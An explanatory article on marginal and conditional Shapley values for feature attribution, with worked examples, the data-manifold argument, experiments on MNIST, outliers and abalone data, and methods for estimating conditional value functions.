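# Marginal and Conditional Shapley Values: Staying on the Data Manifold and Resisting Manipulated Explanations

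## What does a Shapley explanation compute, and why does it need a reference distribution?

A Shapley explanation divides a machine-learning model's prediction for a single input among that input's features. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. The model's output averages 0.60 over all applicants, but it is 0.20 for one applicant, and the bank turns her down. She may want to know how much of the 0.40 gap comes from her income and how much from her debts, and an auditor may want to know whether any of it comes from her sex. Methods that assign a number to each feature are called feature attribution methods. Shapley values are among the most popular, partly because they treat the model as a black box. Computing them only requires changing the inputs and observing the output, so the same procedure works for a neural network and a decision tree.

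For a linear model, each feature's contribution is simply its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give the example f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where both features are uniformly distributed from −1 to 1. At the input (1/2, 1/3), x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes −1. These contributions cancel, so the output equals the average output, 4.

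Hiding one feature at a time can give misleading credit when features interact. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 as long as either of its values is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time would credit neither. Yet someone who could see neither value would put the chance of a 1 at only 3/4. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead hid every possible subset of the features and combined the results with a formula from game theory. It gives each value a credit of 1/8, and the two credits add up to the difference between 1 and 3/4.

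### Shapley's formula

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to split the earnings of a team among its players. Call the set of all n players N, and call any subset S of them a coalition. A value function v(S) gives the amount that the coalition S would earn without the others. The Shapley value of player i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

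The right-hand bracket is the amount that player i adds by joining S. The fraction in front of it is the probability that, if the players enter a room one at a time in random order, i arrives to find exactly the members of S there. This happens in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders, because the members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders and the remaining players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average, over all orders of arrival, of what player i adds on arriving. With three players, i arrives first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and second in a third. When i arrives second, each of the other two players is equally likely to be the one already there.

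When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the players are the model's features. The coalition S is the set of features whose values the calculation treats as known, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Suppose the loan model has just two features, income and debts, and its expected output is 0.60 when neither is known, 0.40 with only this applicant's income known, 0.50 with only her debts known, and 0.20 with both. If income enters first, it lowers the output by 0.20, and debts lower it by another 0.20. If debts enter first, they lower it by 0.10, and income lowers it by 0.30. Averaged over the two orders, income gets −0.25 and debts get −0.15.

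Shapley showed that his formula is the only rule with four properties, and much of its appeal in machine learning rests on that theorem. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, spell out what each property means for a model:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. For the applicant, −0.25 and −0.15 account for the entire gap of −0.40 between her prediction and the average one.
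- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal credit.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of smaller models, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Zero credit for an irrelevant player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

All four rules are about v. They hold for any values of v(S), so they don't help in choosing those values. Even the zero-credit rule covers only a feature that leaves v unchanged, so whether it covers a feature the model never uses depends on how v treats missing features.

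### Filling in the missing features

We have not yet explained where the loan example's figure of 0.40 for "only her income known" comes from. A trained model needs a complete input, so the bank's model cannot compute anything from her income alone. Someone has to choose how to fill in the missing features. That choice determines the value function, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard as often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure.

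One option is to train a separate model for every coalition, using only the features in it. With 20 features that means more than a million models, none of which is the one the bank uses. Another is to fill in the missing features from a single fixed baseline, such as an average applicant, but the explanation then depends on the baseline. The usual practice is to fill them in many times with values drawn from a reference distribution and average the model's outputs. Most papers use one of two reference distributions.

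Marginal Shapley values use

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], with X_rest drawn from its own distribution.

Here x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for random values of all the other features. To compute v for "income known", the analyst picks a person at random from the data, replaces that person's income with the applicant's, runs the model on the result, and repeats this many times. The applicant's income doesn't affect which people the analyst picks. The other features keep their usual relationships with one another because they come from the same person, but they lose their relationship with the known features.

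Conditional Shapley values use

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

This is the model's average output over people who share the applicant's income. If people on that income tend to be young and to rent their homes, the values filled in for the other features will mostly describe young renters. The formula is hard to apply because few people in a data set have exactly the applicant's income, and there may be nobody with the same income, age and occupation. In most applications, the conditional distribution therefore has to be estimated.

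The two formulas give the same result when the features are independent. Knowing x_S then gives no information about the other features, so p(x_rest | x_S) equals p(x_rest), and both formulas average the same outputs with the same weights. Sarpong and Commey make the stronger claim that the value functions agree *only* under independence. This is right if they must agree for every model, but they can agree for a particular model even when the features are dependent. For example, a model with a constant output gets the same v from either formula, however correlated its inputs are.

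They also coincide, for any data distribution, when no feature is known, where both give the model's average output, and when every feature is known, where both give the prediction f(x). By efficiency, marginal and conditional Shapley values for a given prediction therefore have the same total. The choice of reference distribution affects only how much of the applicant's 0.40 gap each feature receives.

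### Spliced inputs and the data manifold

Marginal sampling joins some feature values of one data point to the remaining values of another, and the spliced input may not describe any real person. Frye, Rowat and Feige give an example from census data, where one column records marital status and another a person's relationship within the household. If the known value is "never married" and the randomly drawn one is "husband", the model has to predict the income of a husband who has never married.

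Such inputs lie off the data manifold, the region of input space where real data are found. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make this idea precise in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* by supposing that d hidden variables, plus a little noise, generate all n features, with d smaller than n. The data then lie close to a d-dimensional surface inside the n-dimensional space, and every real data point approximately satisfies n − d constraints. For example, age and year of birth are two features that depend on one hidden quantity, so all real people lie close to the line on which age plus year of birth equals the current year. A splice that gives a 30-year-old the birth year 1950 falls far from that line.

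Few data sets obey equations as exact as this one. In practice, "on the manifold" means in a region where the density of the data is not negligible. This is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose the cut-off. Some splices are realistic, since a 30-year-old may happen to receive the birth year of another 30-year-old. But realistic splices become rarer as the number of features grows and as the features depend more tightly on one another. In images they hardly ever occur. Frye and colleagues show a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, with some of its pixels kept and the others taken from different images. The five splices they print are clearly unlike the images a digit classifier sees in training.

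This matters because training constrains a model only where there are data. Two models can agree on every real applicant and still give quite different outputs for a never-married husband. Marginal Shapley values depend on those outputs, but exact conditional values do not, because the conditional distribution assigns impossible combinations zero probability.

### The names of the variants

The literature uses several names for these two quantities, and one of the names is ambiguous. Marginal values are also called "off-manifold", because the spliced inputs can lie off the data manifold. Conditional values are also called "on-manifold" or "observational", because they reflect what one would observe among people who have the known values.

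The name "interventional" is ambiguous. It comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal theory, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value, written do(X = x). For example, people with high incomes tend to be older than average, so learning that someone earns a lot is evidence about their age, but giving someone a pay rise does not make them older.

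Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply this distinction to the model as a piece of software. They separate a person's true features from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. The inputs cause the output, and no input causes another: typing a different income into the form leaves the age field as it was. Setting the inputs in S therefore leaves the other inputs with their ordinary joint distribution, and so

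E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. On this assumption "interventional" and "marginal" mean the same thing, and Janzing and his co-authors go on to argue that marginal values are the correct ones for explaining a model.

Without the assumption, the two differ. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the do-operator but applies it to the real-world features, which may affect one another. Suppose education raises income, income has no effect on education, and nothing else connects them. Setting a person's education then shifts their likely income, so when education is the known feature, income comes from its distribution given education, as it does for a conditional value. Setting income does not change education, so when income is the known feature, education comes from its own overall distribution,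 as it does for a marginal value. A causal Shapley value is a third kind of quantity, and computing it requires some knowledge of which features affect which.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, accordingly treat marginal values as a special case of interventional ones. Sarpong and Commey use "marginal" and "interventional" as synonyms. Readers who see "interventional Shapley values" in a paper therefore have to check whether its definition allows the features to influence one another.

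Frye, Rowat and Feige's asymmetric Shapley values incorporate causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional value function but change the weights on the orderings, for example by counting only those in which known causes enter before their effects. This reweighting gives up the symmetry property.

### How marginal sampling became the usual practice

Some early Shapley methods avoided the problem of missing features by retraining the model on every subset of features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes one of these, Shapley regression values, which measures the importance of correlated features in a linear model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also retrained the classifier for each subset in 2009.

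Their 2010 paper dropped retraining and instead kept the original classifier, averaging its output over all possible combinations of the missing values with equal weight on each. This uniform distribution is also a reference distribution, but it ignores how common values are in the data, so a combination that nobody has counts as much as one that half the population has.

By 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had arrived at something close to current practice. They defined the value of a coalition as the model's expected output given the known values, which is a conditional expectation. To compute it, they assumed that the features are independent, which let them splice values from one data point into another. In their example, putting the first and third values of ⟨3, 5, 7⟩ into ⟨2, 4, 6⟩ gives ⟨3, 4, 7⟩. The algorithm picks a random ordering of the features and a random data point, then builds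 two spliced inputs that differ only in feature i. The difference between the model's outputs on these inputs, averaged over many samples, estimates the Shapley value of i. Each sample takes two runs of the model, and the algorithm doesn't have to go through all the subsets.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this method to cover other explanation techniques. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which also moved from a conditional definition to marginal sampling. They define SHAP values by the conditional expectation E[f(z) | z_S], noting that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. They offer two optional assumptions that make this expectation easier to compute. If the features are independent, it becomes the marginal expectation. If the model is also linear, a single run with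 the missing features set to their means is enough. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, recovers Shapley values from a weighted linear regression and needs fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. It usually fills in the missing features by marginal sampling.

When features are correlated, the definition in the 2017 paper and its best-known algorithm give different quantities. Some researchers, including Aas and colleagues in 2019, saw this as a defect in the algorithm and tried to estimate the conditional expectation properly. Janzing and colleagues thought the definition was at fault, and wrote partly to dissuade others from "improving" SHAP in that way. They also report that the SHAP developers had by then changed the software's method for decision trees from an attempt to estimate the conditional expectation to one that uses the marginal expectation.

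## How do marginal and conditional Shapley values differ on the same model?

A data set with 100 rows and two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show the difference. The features could be two questions on a form, where nearly everyone gives the same answer to both. Both features are 0 in 49 rows and both are 1 in another 49. Of the remaining two rows, one has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the other has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Model f returns x₁ and model g returns x₂, each without using the other feature. The two models give the same output on 98 of the 100 rows.

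For the input (1, 1), both models output 1, and both average 0.5 over the data. For each model, v is therefore 0.5 when no feature is known and 1 when both are known, and the Shapley values of the two features sum to the difference, 0.5. The choice of reference distribution affects v only for the two coalitions that contain a single feature.

When only x₂ is known, the conditional calculation for model f keeps the 50 rows in which x₂ is 1 and discards the rest. In 49 of those 50 rows x₁ is also 1, so v is 0.98. The marginal calculation keeps all 100 rows and overwrites x₂ with 1 in each. This doesn't change x₁, which is 1 in half of the rows, so v is 0.5. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) also describes the two methods as selecting rows of a table or overwriting a column. If only x₁ is known, f returns 1 whatever the value of x₂, so both methods give 1.

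| | f, marginal | f, conditional | g, marginal | g, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(x₁ only) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| v(x₂ only) | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can enter. In the conditional explanation of f, if x₁ enters first, it raises v from 0.5 to 1, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ enters first, it raises v from 0.5 to 0.98, and x₁ adds the remaining 0.02. The averages are 0.26 for x₁ and 0.24 for x₂. In the marginal explanation of f, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so x₁ gets the whole 0.5.

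The marginal explanations of f and g are opposites, even though the models differ on only two rows in a hundred. This is because overwriting x₂ with 1 turns half of the table into (0, 1) rows, a combination that only one original row has. On those rows f returns 0 and g returns 1, so their marginal values for "x₂ only" differ by 0.5. The conditional calculation gives (0, 1) a weight of only 1/50, so the corresponding values differ by 0.02.

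The conditional explanations nearly agree, as the models do. But the conditional explanation of f gives almost half of the credit to x₂, which f never uses, and researchers disagree about whether that is an error. People who rely on standard software will usually see the marginal answer because, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision trees, use the marginal value function by default.

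### How correlation moves credit between features

The credit x₂ gets from f depends on how reliably x₂ predicts x₁. Suppose each feature is still 1 in half of the rows, and let c be the probability that x₁ is 1 when x₂ is 1. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ at (1, 1) is then (c − 0.5)/2. If the features are independent, c is 0.5 and x₂ gets no credit. If they are always equal, c is 1 and each feature gets 0.25, so the conditional explanations of f and g are identical. Janzing and colleagues used this extreme case to argue against conditional values.

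Rozenfeld gives a formula for any linear model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley values are

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁).

The derivation requires the expected value of each feature, given the other, to be ρ times the other's value, which is true of jointly normal features and of any two binary features on this scale. The marginal values are β₁x₁ and β₂x₂. The terms containing ρ cancel when the two conditional values are added, so correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. If β₁ is 0, the model doesn't use x₁, but its conditional value φ₁ is still (ρ/2)β₂x₁. Rozenfeld considers this the main problem with conditional values and recommends marginal ones.

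Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, Rozenfeld's formula gives conditional values of 2 + ρ/2 for x₂ and 3 − ρ/2 for x₃. As ρ approaches 1, both approach 2.5, while the marginal values stay at 2 and 3.

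Chen and colleagues also tested this on health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed explanations that included body mass index (BMI), which the model did not use. The marginal explanation gave BMI no credit, while the conditional explanation gave it some and made the other features relatively less important. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* explains why, using a model that takes BMI but not weight as an input. If weight is known and BMI is not, the conditional calculation considers only values of BMI that are plausible for a person of that weight, so learning the weight changes the model's expected output.

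The health-records result also means that a conditional explanation depends on which features the analyst includes. Adding a feature that the model doesn't use can change the credit given to the features it does use, which cannot happen with marginal values.

Unused features are common in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients with a method that sets the coefficients of less useful features to zero. The model did not use seven of the ten features, but their conditional Shapley values were still non-zero.

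The difference can matter to an auditor. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a removals company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. When the model recommends a man who is a good lifter, the marginal explanation gives 0.10 to his sex and nothing to lifting. The conditional explanation gives 0.05 to each, because knowing that an applicant is a good lifter reveals that he is a man. Merrick and Taly call the conditional result misleading from a fairness perspective. It shows that sex matters, but an auditor could not tell from it that the model ignores lifting.

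### Why conditional sampling stays on the data manifold

The argument in favour of conditional sampling starts from a basic rule of probability. For any coalition S, the joint distribution of the features factorises as

p(x) = p(x_S) × p(x_rest | x_S).

Suppose an analyst draws a row from the data, keeps the features in S, and replaces the others with a sample from p(x_rest | x_S), their distribution given the features she kept. The kept features have the distribution p(x_S) because they come from a real row, so the completed rows have the distribution p(x), the same as fresh data.

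In the two-feature example, erasing x₁ from every row and refilling it conditionally on x₂ would, on average, again give 49 rows of (0, 0), 49 rows of (1, 1) and one row of each mismatch. Marginal sampling replaces p(x_rest | x_S) with p(x_rest), which would give an average of 25 rows of each combination. Mismatched rows would then make up half of the table instead of 2%.

When explaining a single prediction, the completed inputs are realistic because each one combines feature values that can occur together. They do not reproduce the whole data distribution, since they all start from one fixed input. For them to be realistic, the input being explained must itself be realistic, because there is no data about what usually accompanies a value of x_S that never occurs. The analyst must also know the conditional distribution, since samples from an estimate can leave the manifold too.

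The factorisation also limits how much the conditional explanations of two similar models can differ. Suppose the outputs of both models lie between 0 and 1, and the models differ on a fraction δ of the data. For any coalition S, the completed inputs have the same distribution as the data, so the models also differ on a fraction δ of them. Averaged over the data, their values of v(S) therefore differ by at most δ. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two values of v, so the two models' Shapley values differ by at most 2δ on average.

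For f and g, δ is 0.02, so the limit is 0.04, and the actual average difference is about 0.03. The difference at a single input can exceed the limit. For example, at the rare input (1, 0), f returns 1 and g returns 0, and the conditional value of x₁ is 0.74 for f but 0.24 for g.

There is no such limit for marginal values, because they also depend on the models' outputs for unrealistic inputs.

Another argument for conditional values is that if v(S) is the model's prediction from incomplete information, it should obey the laws of probability. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that, for a given data distribution, averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way to extend a model to incomplete inputs consistently with those laws. In the example, f outputs 1 for 98% of the rows in which x₂ is 1, so someone who knows only that x₂ is 1 should forecast an output of 0.98. The marginal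 figure of 0.5 is what they would forecast without knowing x₂.

This resolves the question only if v(S) is meant to be a forecast. Janzing and his co-authors want v(S) to measure what happens to the output when someone sets the inputs in S and leaves the others alone. Setting x₂ to 1 does not change the output of model f, so 0.5 is the correct value under their definition.

### Handwritten digits

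Frye and colleagues ran several experiments to show that the unrealistic inputs do practical harm. They advocate the conditional method, and their employer, the London AI company Faculty, also promoted it in a blog post, *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations* (2020). So it matters whether each experiment had a standard of correctness independent of their preference.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a neural network that classified 98% of the MNIST test images correctly, then used both methods to explain its predictions for randomly chosen digits. For each image, the two explanations divide the same total among the pixels. The conditional explanations concentrated the credit and clearly showed the pen strokes and a few important regions beside them. The marginal explanations mostly spread weaker values over the area around the digit.

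They traced the difference to coalition size. In the marginal calculation, adding a pixel had a large effect on the output mainly when most of the other pixels were already known. With a small coalition, most of the image comes from some other digit, and the network can't make a sensible prediction from the mixture. In the conditional calculation, pixels began to matter when far fewer of the others were known, because the rest of the image was filled in to match the known pixels.

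The researchers also measured how well v(S) predicted the network's output on the complete image. The mean squared error was 0.0448 for marginal splices and 0.0121 for their more accurate conditional method, which uses a surrogate, a second model trained to predict the network's output from an incomplete set of features. They expected the surrogate to score lower because they had trained it to minimise this error, but the size of the gap shows that the known pixels contain a good deal of information about the network's output that marginal sampling doesn't use.

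The clearer pictures are weaker evidence because nobody knows which pixels the network relied on, so neither explanation could be checked. A picture in which the strokes stand out may look right because people recognise digits by their strokes.

### Outliers with a known cause

Frye and his colleagues designed another experiment so that they would know the right answer. They generated 10,000 data points, each with 20 features and a hidden value of either 0 or 1. For 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of the hidden value, so they all lie close to 0 or all close to 1. For the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value, so they disagree with the rest. An outlier might have five features near 1 and fifteen near 0.

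The researchers repeated this at eight noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. On each data set they trained an isolation forest, an outlier detector made of random decision trees, and it separated the outliers from the other points with 100% accuracy. They then explained its output for the outliers and counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features received the five largest Shapley values. Since they had written the formulas that generated the data, they could sample from the exact conditional distributions instead of estimating them.

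About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and about two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often across the whole range. In one example, the marginal explanation gave the seventh feature, which was normal, more credit than three of the five abnormal features.

The errors arise because splicing creates new outliers. For the outlier with five features near 1 and fifteen near 0, the coalition might contain only features 6 to 10, which are all near 0 and look normal together. Marginal sampling fills in the other fifteen features from a random data point. About half the time, that point has the hidden value 1, so the spliced input has five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, unlike any normal point. The detector can therefore report an outlier before any of the abnormal features has entered the coalition, which makes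 it hard to see what those features add.

Conditional sampling avoids this. Given five features near 0, the remaining ones will almost always be near 0 too, so the completed input looks normal. The researchers compared the detector's outputs in the two calculations. For coalitions without any of the first five features, conditional sampling produced outputs that matched those on real data, while marginal sampling produced a very different distribution.

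This is stronger evidence than the digits because the cause of each outlier is known, but it has two limits. First, the conditional method used the exact distributions, which analysts of real data do not have, so the experiment does not test the effect of errors in estimating them. Second, the correct answer describes how the data were generated. A defender of marginal values could reply that the task was to explain the detector, which may classify every point correctly while relying more on some of the five features than on others, or partly on normal ones. The seventh feature could then deserve some of its credit. But an explanation of why this point is an outlier would be hard to defend if it depended on outliers that the explanation method itself created.

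### Negative contributions to accuracy

Splicing also affects averages over a whole data set. A global Shapley value measures a feature's contribution to a model's overall performance. Frye and his colleagues take the probability that the model gives to each data point's correct label, divide it among the features with Shapley's formula, and average each feature's share over the data. The global values add up to the model's accuracy minus a baseline that depends on how common each label is. Here, "accuracy" means the accuracy the model would have if it drew its answers at random from its predicted probabilities. Each global value can naturally be read as the part of this accuracy that comes from that feature.

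Marginal sampling can make a useful feature's global value negative. The researchers illustrate this with two binary features, which one can think of as disease severity and treatment intensity. The label is whether the patient dies. Severely ill patients usually get intensive treatment and are also more likely to die. Among equally ill patients, intensive treatment slightly lowers the risk of death.

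To see how the sign changes, suppose that 45% of patients have a mild illness and light treatment, 45% have a severe illness and intensive treatment, and 5% have each of the other two combinations. With light treatment, the risk of death is 0.2 for mild cases and 0.9 for severe ones. Intensive treatment lowers both risks by 0.1. A model that has learned these risks exactly will predict a lower risk under intensive treatment at either severity. Yet 73% of intensively treated patients die, compared with 27% of the others, because more of them had a severe illness.

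The marginal value of treatment reflects only the model's 0.1 reduction. It moves the prediction towards survival for most intensively treated patients, but most of them die, so the global value is −0.023. The conditional value also reflects that intensive treatment is evidence of severe illness, and its global value is 0.054. In both cases, the values of the two features sum to 0.194.

According to Frye and his co-authors, the negative number would wrongly suggest that treatment information harms the model's performance. They are right that it can't be read as a share of the accuracy. But for an individual patient, the marginal value correctly shows that this model lowers the predicted risk when treatment is intensive. The example is therefore a better argument against averaging marginal values to measure performance than against using them to describe single predictions.

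The same thing happened with real data. Abalone are sea snails whose age is found by cutting the shell and counting rings under a microscope. A well-known data set records each animal's sex, three measurements of size and four of weight. Frye and his colleagues trained a neural network to predict from these whether an abalone was older or younger than the median, and it was right 78% of the time. The marginal and conditional global values differed drastically. The marginal method gave one feature a large negative value, while the conditional values were positive with both of their estimation methods.

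The features in this data set are unusually strongly correlated. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of the seven physical measurements, and a maximum of 0.99. Marginal sampling therefore creates many impossible abalones, such as long ones that weigh almost nothing. The Abalone result shows how badly the marginal method can fail when features are strongly correlated, but not how often that happens in other data.

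*Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) describes a separate test on the same animals, with a random forest that predicted the number of rings. For one abalone, the paper's proposed conditional method gave all seven measurements Shapley values of the same sign and similar size. The marginal values varied much more, and some had the opposite sign. As with the digits, there was no true explanation for comparison, so the researchers checked the sampled inputs. They fixed the shell weight at 0.1 and sampled the other measurements. Marginal sampling produced combinations far outside the range of the training data. One of the conditional methods, a Gaussian copula, did too. It models the dependence between features with a normal distribution, and it failed to capture how closely the measurements of the smallest animals are related.

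## How are conditional Shapley values estimated?

The Gaussian copula's failure on small abalone is one case of a general difficulty. A marginal calculation needs only the data set, because the missing features always come from randomly chosen rows. A conditional calculation also requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which is different for every coalition. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and all except the empty and full ones need a conditional distribution. The eight features of an abalone therefore need 254 distributions. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the number has 237 digits.

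Analysts can estimate the Shapley sum from a sample of coalitions, but they still need v(S) for each one. Some methods draw values for the missing features from an estimate of the conditional distribution, run the model on the completed inputs and average its outputs. Others use regression to predict the model's output from the known features alone.

### Averaging over similar data points

The simplest estimate of v for "income known" is the model's average output over the people in the data who have exactly the applicant's income. This estimate assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Frye and colleagues could use it on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, because the ten answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so matches are easy to find. But the method only works when there are few features and each takes few values.

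Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that when every value in the data is unique, all features get the same Shapley value, even those the model doesn't use. Suppose the loan applicant is in the data and nobody else shares her exact income, debts or any other value. For any coalition with at least one feature, the only matching row is her own, so v is her own prediction, 0.20. Whichever feature enters first therefore lowers v from 0.60 to 0.20, and the rest don't change it. Each of the n features comes first in 1/n of the orders, so each gets −0.40/n, or −0.02 if there are 20 features.

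One remedy is to accept near matches. Aas, Jullum and Løland measured how far each training row is from the applicant on the known features, using a distance that accounts for the features' scales and correlations. They converted the distances into weights with a bell-shaped curve, so that closer rows count for more, and kept the closest rows that together made up a set share of the total weight, such as 95%. Each of these rows supplies values for the applicant's missing features, and v(S) is the weighted average of the model's outputs.

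If the curve is very narrow, only exact matches count and the equal-credit problem returns. If it is very wide, all rows count equally and the method gives marginal values. A good width in between may not exist when the coalition is large, because few people resemble the applicant in ten respects at once. The distance also requires numerical features, so categories such as occupation need recoding.

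### Assuming a distribution

Aas, Jullum and Løland also proposed assuming that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution. The analyst then only has to estimate the features' means μ and their covariance matrix Σ, and a standard formula gives every conditional distribution. Given x_S, the missing features are again normal, with

mean = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

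covariance = Σ_rest,rest − Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ Σ_S,rest.

The subscripts indicate blocks of the matrix, so Σ_rest,S holds the covariances between missing and known features. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, if the first is 2, the second has a conditional mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A marginal calculation would use a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the second feature.

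Incomes and debts are skewed, so a normal distribution fits them poorly. The Gaussian copula, the third of Aas, Jullum and Løland's proposals, assumes normality only for the dependence between features. It first replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, so an income higher than 97.7% of incomes becomes 2. If the converted incomes and debts have a correlation of 0.9, the method draws converted debts for that income from a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.44. It then converts each draw back to a debt. For example, a draw of 1.5 is higher than 93% of a standard normal distribution, so it becomes a debt higher than 93% of the debts in the data.

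This keeps each feature's own distribution, but it still requires the dependence to have a particular form, which the smallest abalone did not fit.

### A variational autoencoder

Frye and colleagues wanted a method that would work on images and on mixtures of numbers and categories, so they trained neural networks to learn the conditional distributions. They started from a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder converts a complete data point x into a distribution over a few hidden variables z, and a decoder converts z back into a data point. They then added a masked encoder, which produces a distribution over z from the known features alone. In its input, they replaced each missing feature with −1, a value that never occurs in the data.

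During training, they hid random sets of features. The training objective rewarded the decoder for reproducing the complete data point and penalised the masked encoder when its distribution over z differed from the ordinary encoder's. A further penalty kept the hidden variables close to a smooth, simple distribution. To fill in missing features, the analyst runs the masked encoder on x_S, draws a value of z and decodes it. In symbols, the estimated distribution is

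p̂(x′ | x_S) = ∫ p(x′ | z) r(z | x_S) dz,

where r is the masked encoder and p the decoder. One set of networks handles every coalition. It also learns only about the data, so it can serve for any number of models trained on the same features.

The number of hidden variables corresponds to the dimension of the data manifold. Frye and his colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16, and chose the number that gave the lowest error on held-out data. This was 2 for the abalone data, whose measurements nearly all reflect size, and 16 for MNIST.

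Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, object that the decoder generates the whole data point, including the known features. An applicant's generated income may therefore differ slightly from the income the analyst specified. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to all autoencoders. A later version called VAEAC treats only the missing features as unknown, and the analyst combines the generated values with the real known ones. A more basic limitation is that the networks learn to imitate the data without regard to the model being explained. They may use their capacity on details that don't affect the model's output and miss others that do.

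### A surrogate model

Frye and colleagues' other method trains a surrogate model, g, on the known features alone. They took a real data point, chose a coalition at random with the probabilities in Shapley's formula, replaced the remaining features with −1, and trained a neural network to minimise the squared error

( f(x) − g(x_S) )².

No spliced or generated inputs are involved. Nothing in the loss mentions a conditional distribution either, but the conditional expectation is what minimises it.

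To see why, fix a coalition S and known values x_S. The surrogate has to give a single number c for all the data points that share these values, although f gives them different outputs. Let m be the average of those outputs, m = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. Writing f(X) − c as ( f(X) − m ) + ( m − c ) and squaring gives

E[ ( f(X) − c )² | x_S ] = E[ ( f(X) − m )² | x_S ] + ( m − c )².

The cross term, 2( m − c ) E[ f(X) − m | x_S ], is zero because m is the average of f(X) given x_S. The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is zero when c = m and positive otherwise. The error is therefore smallest at c = m, which is the conditional value function. This holds for each coalition and each x_S separately, so a surrogate that minimises the total error gives the right v(S) everywhere.

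The 100-row example from the previous section shows both terms. When x₂ is 1, model f outputs 1 in 49 rows and 0 in the other. The best forecast is 0.98, and its mean squared error is 0.0196. The marginal forecast of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, which is 0.0196 plus 0.48², the squared difference between the two forecasts.

The error can reach zero only if the known features always determine the model's output. Otherwise, even a perfect estimate of v(S) leaves the first term of the formula, the variation in output among data points that share the known values. A method can reduce only the second term, its own error in estimating v(S).

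Frye and colleagues used this squared error to score both of their methods on test data, alongside marginal sampling:

| Data set | Marginal | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

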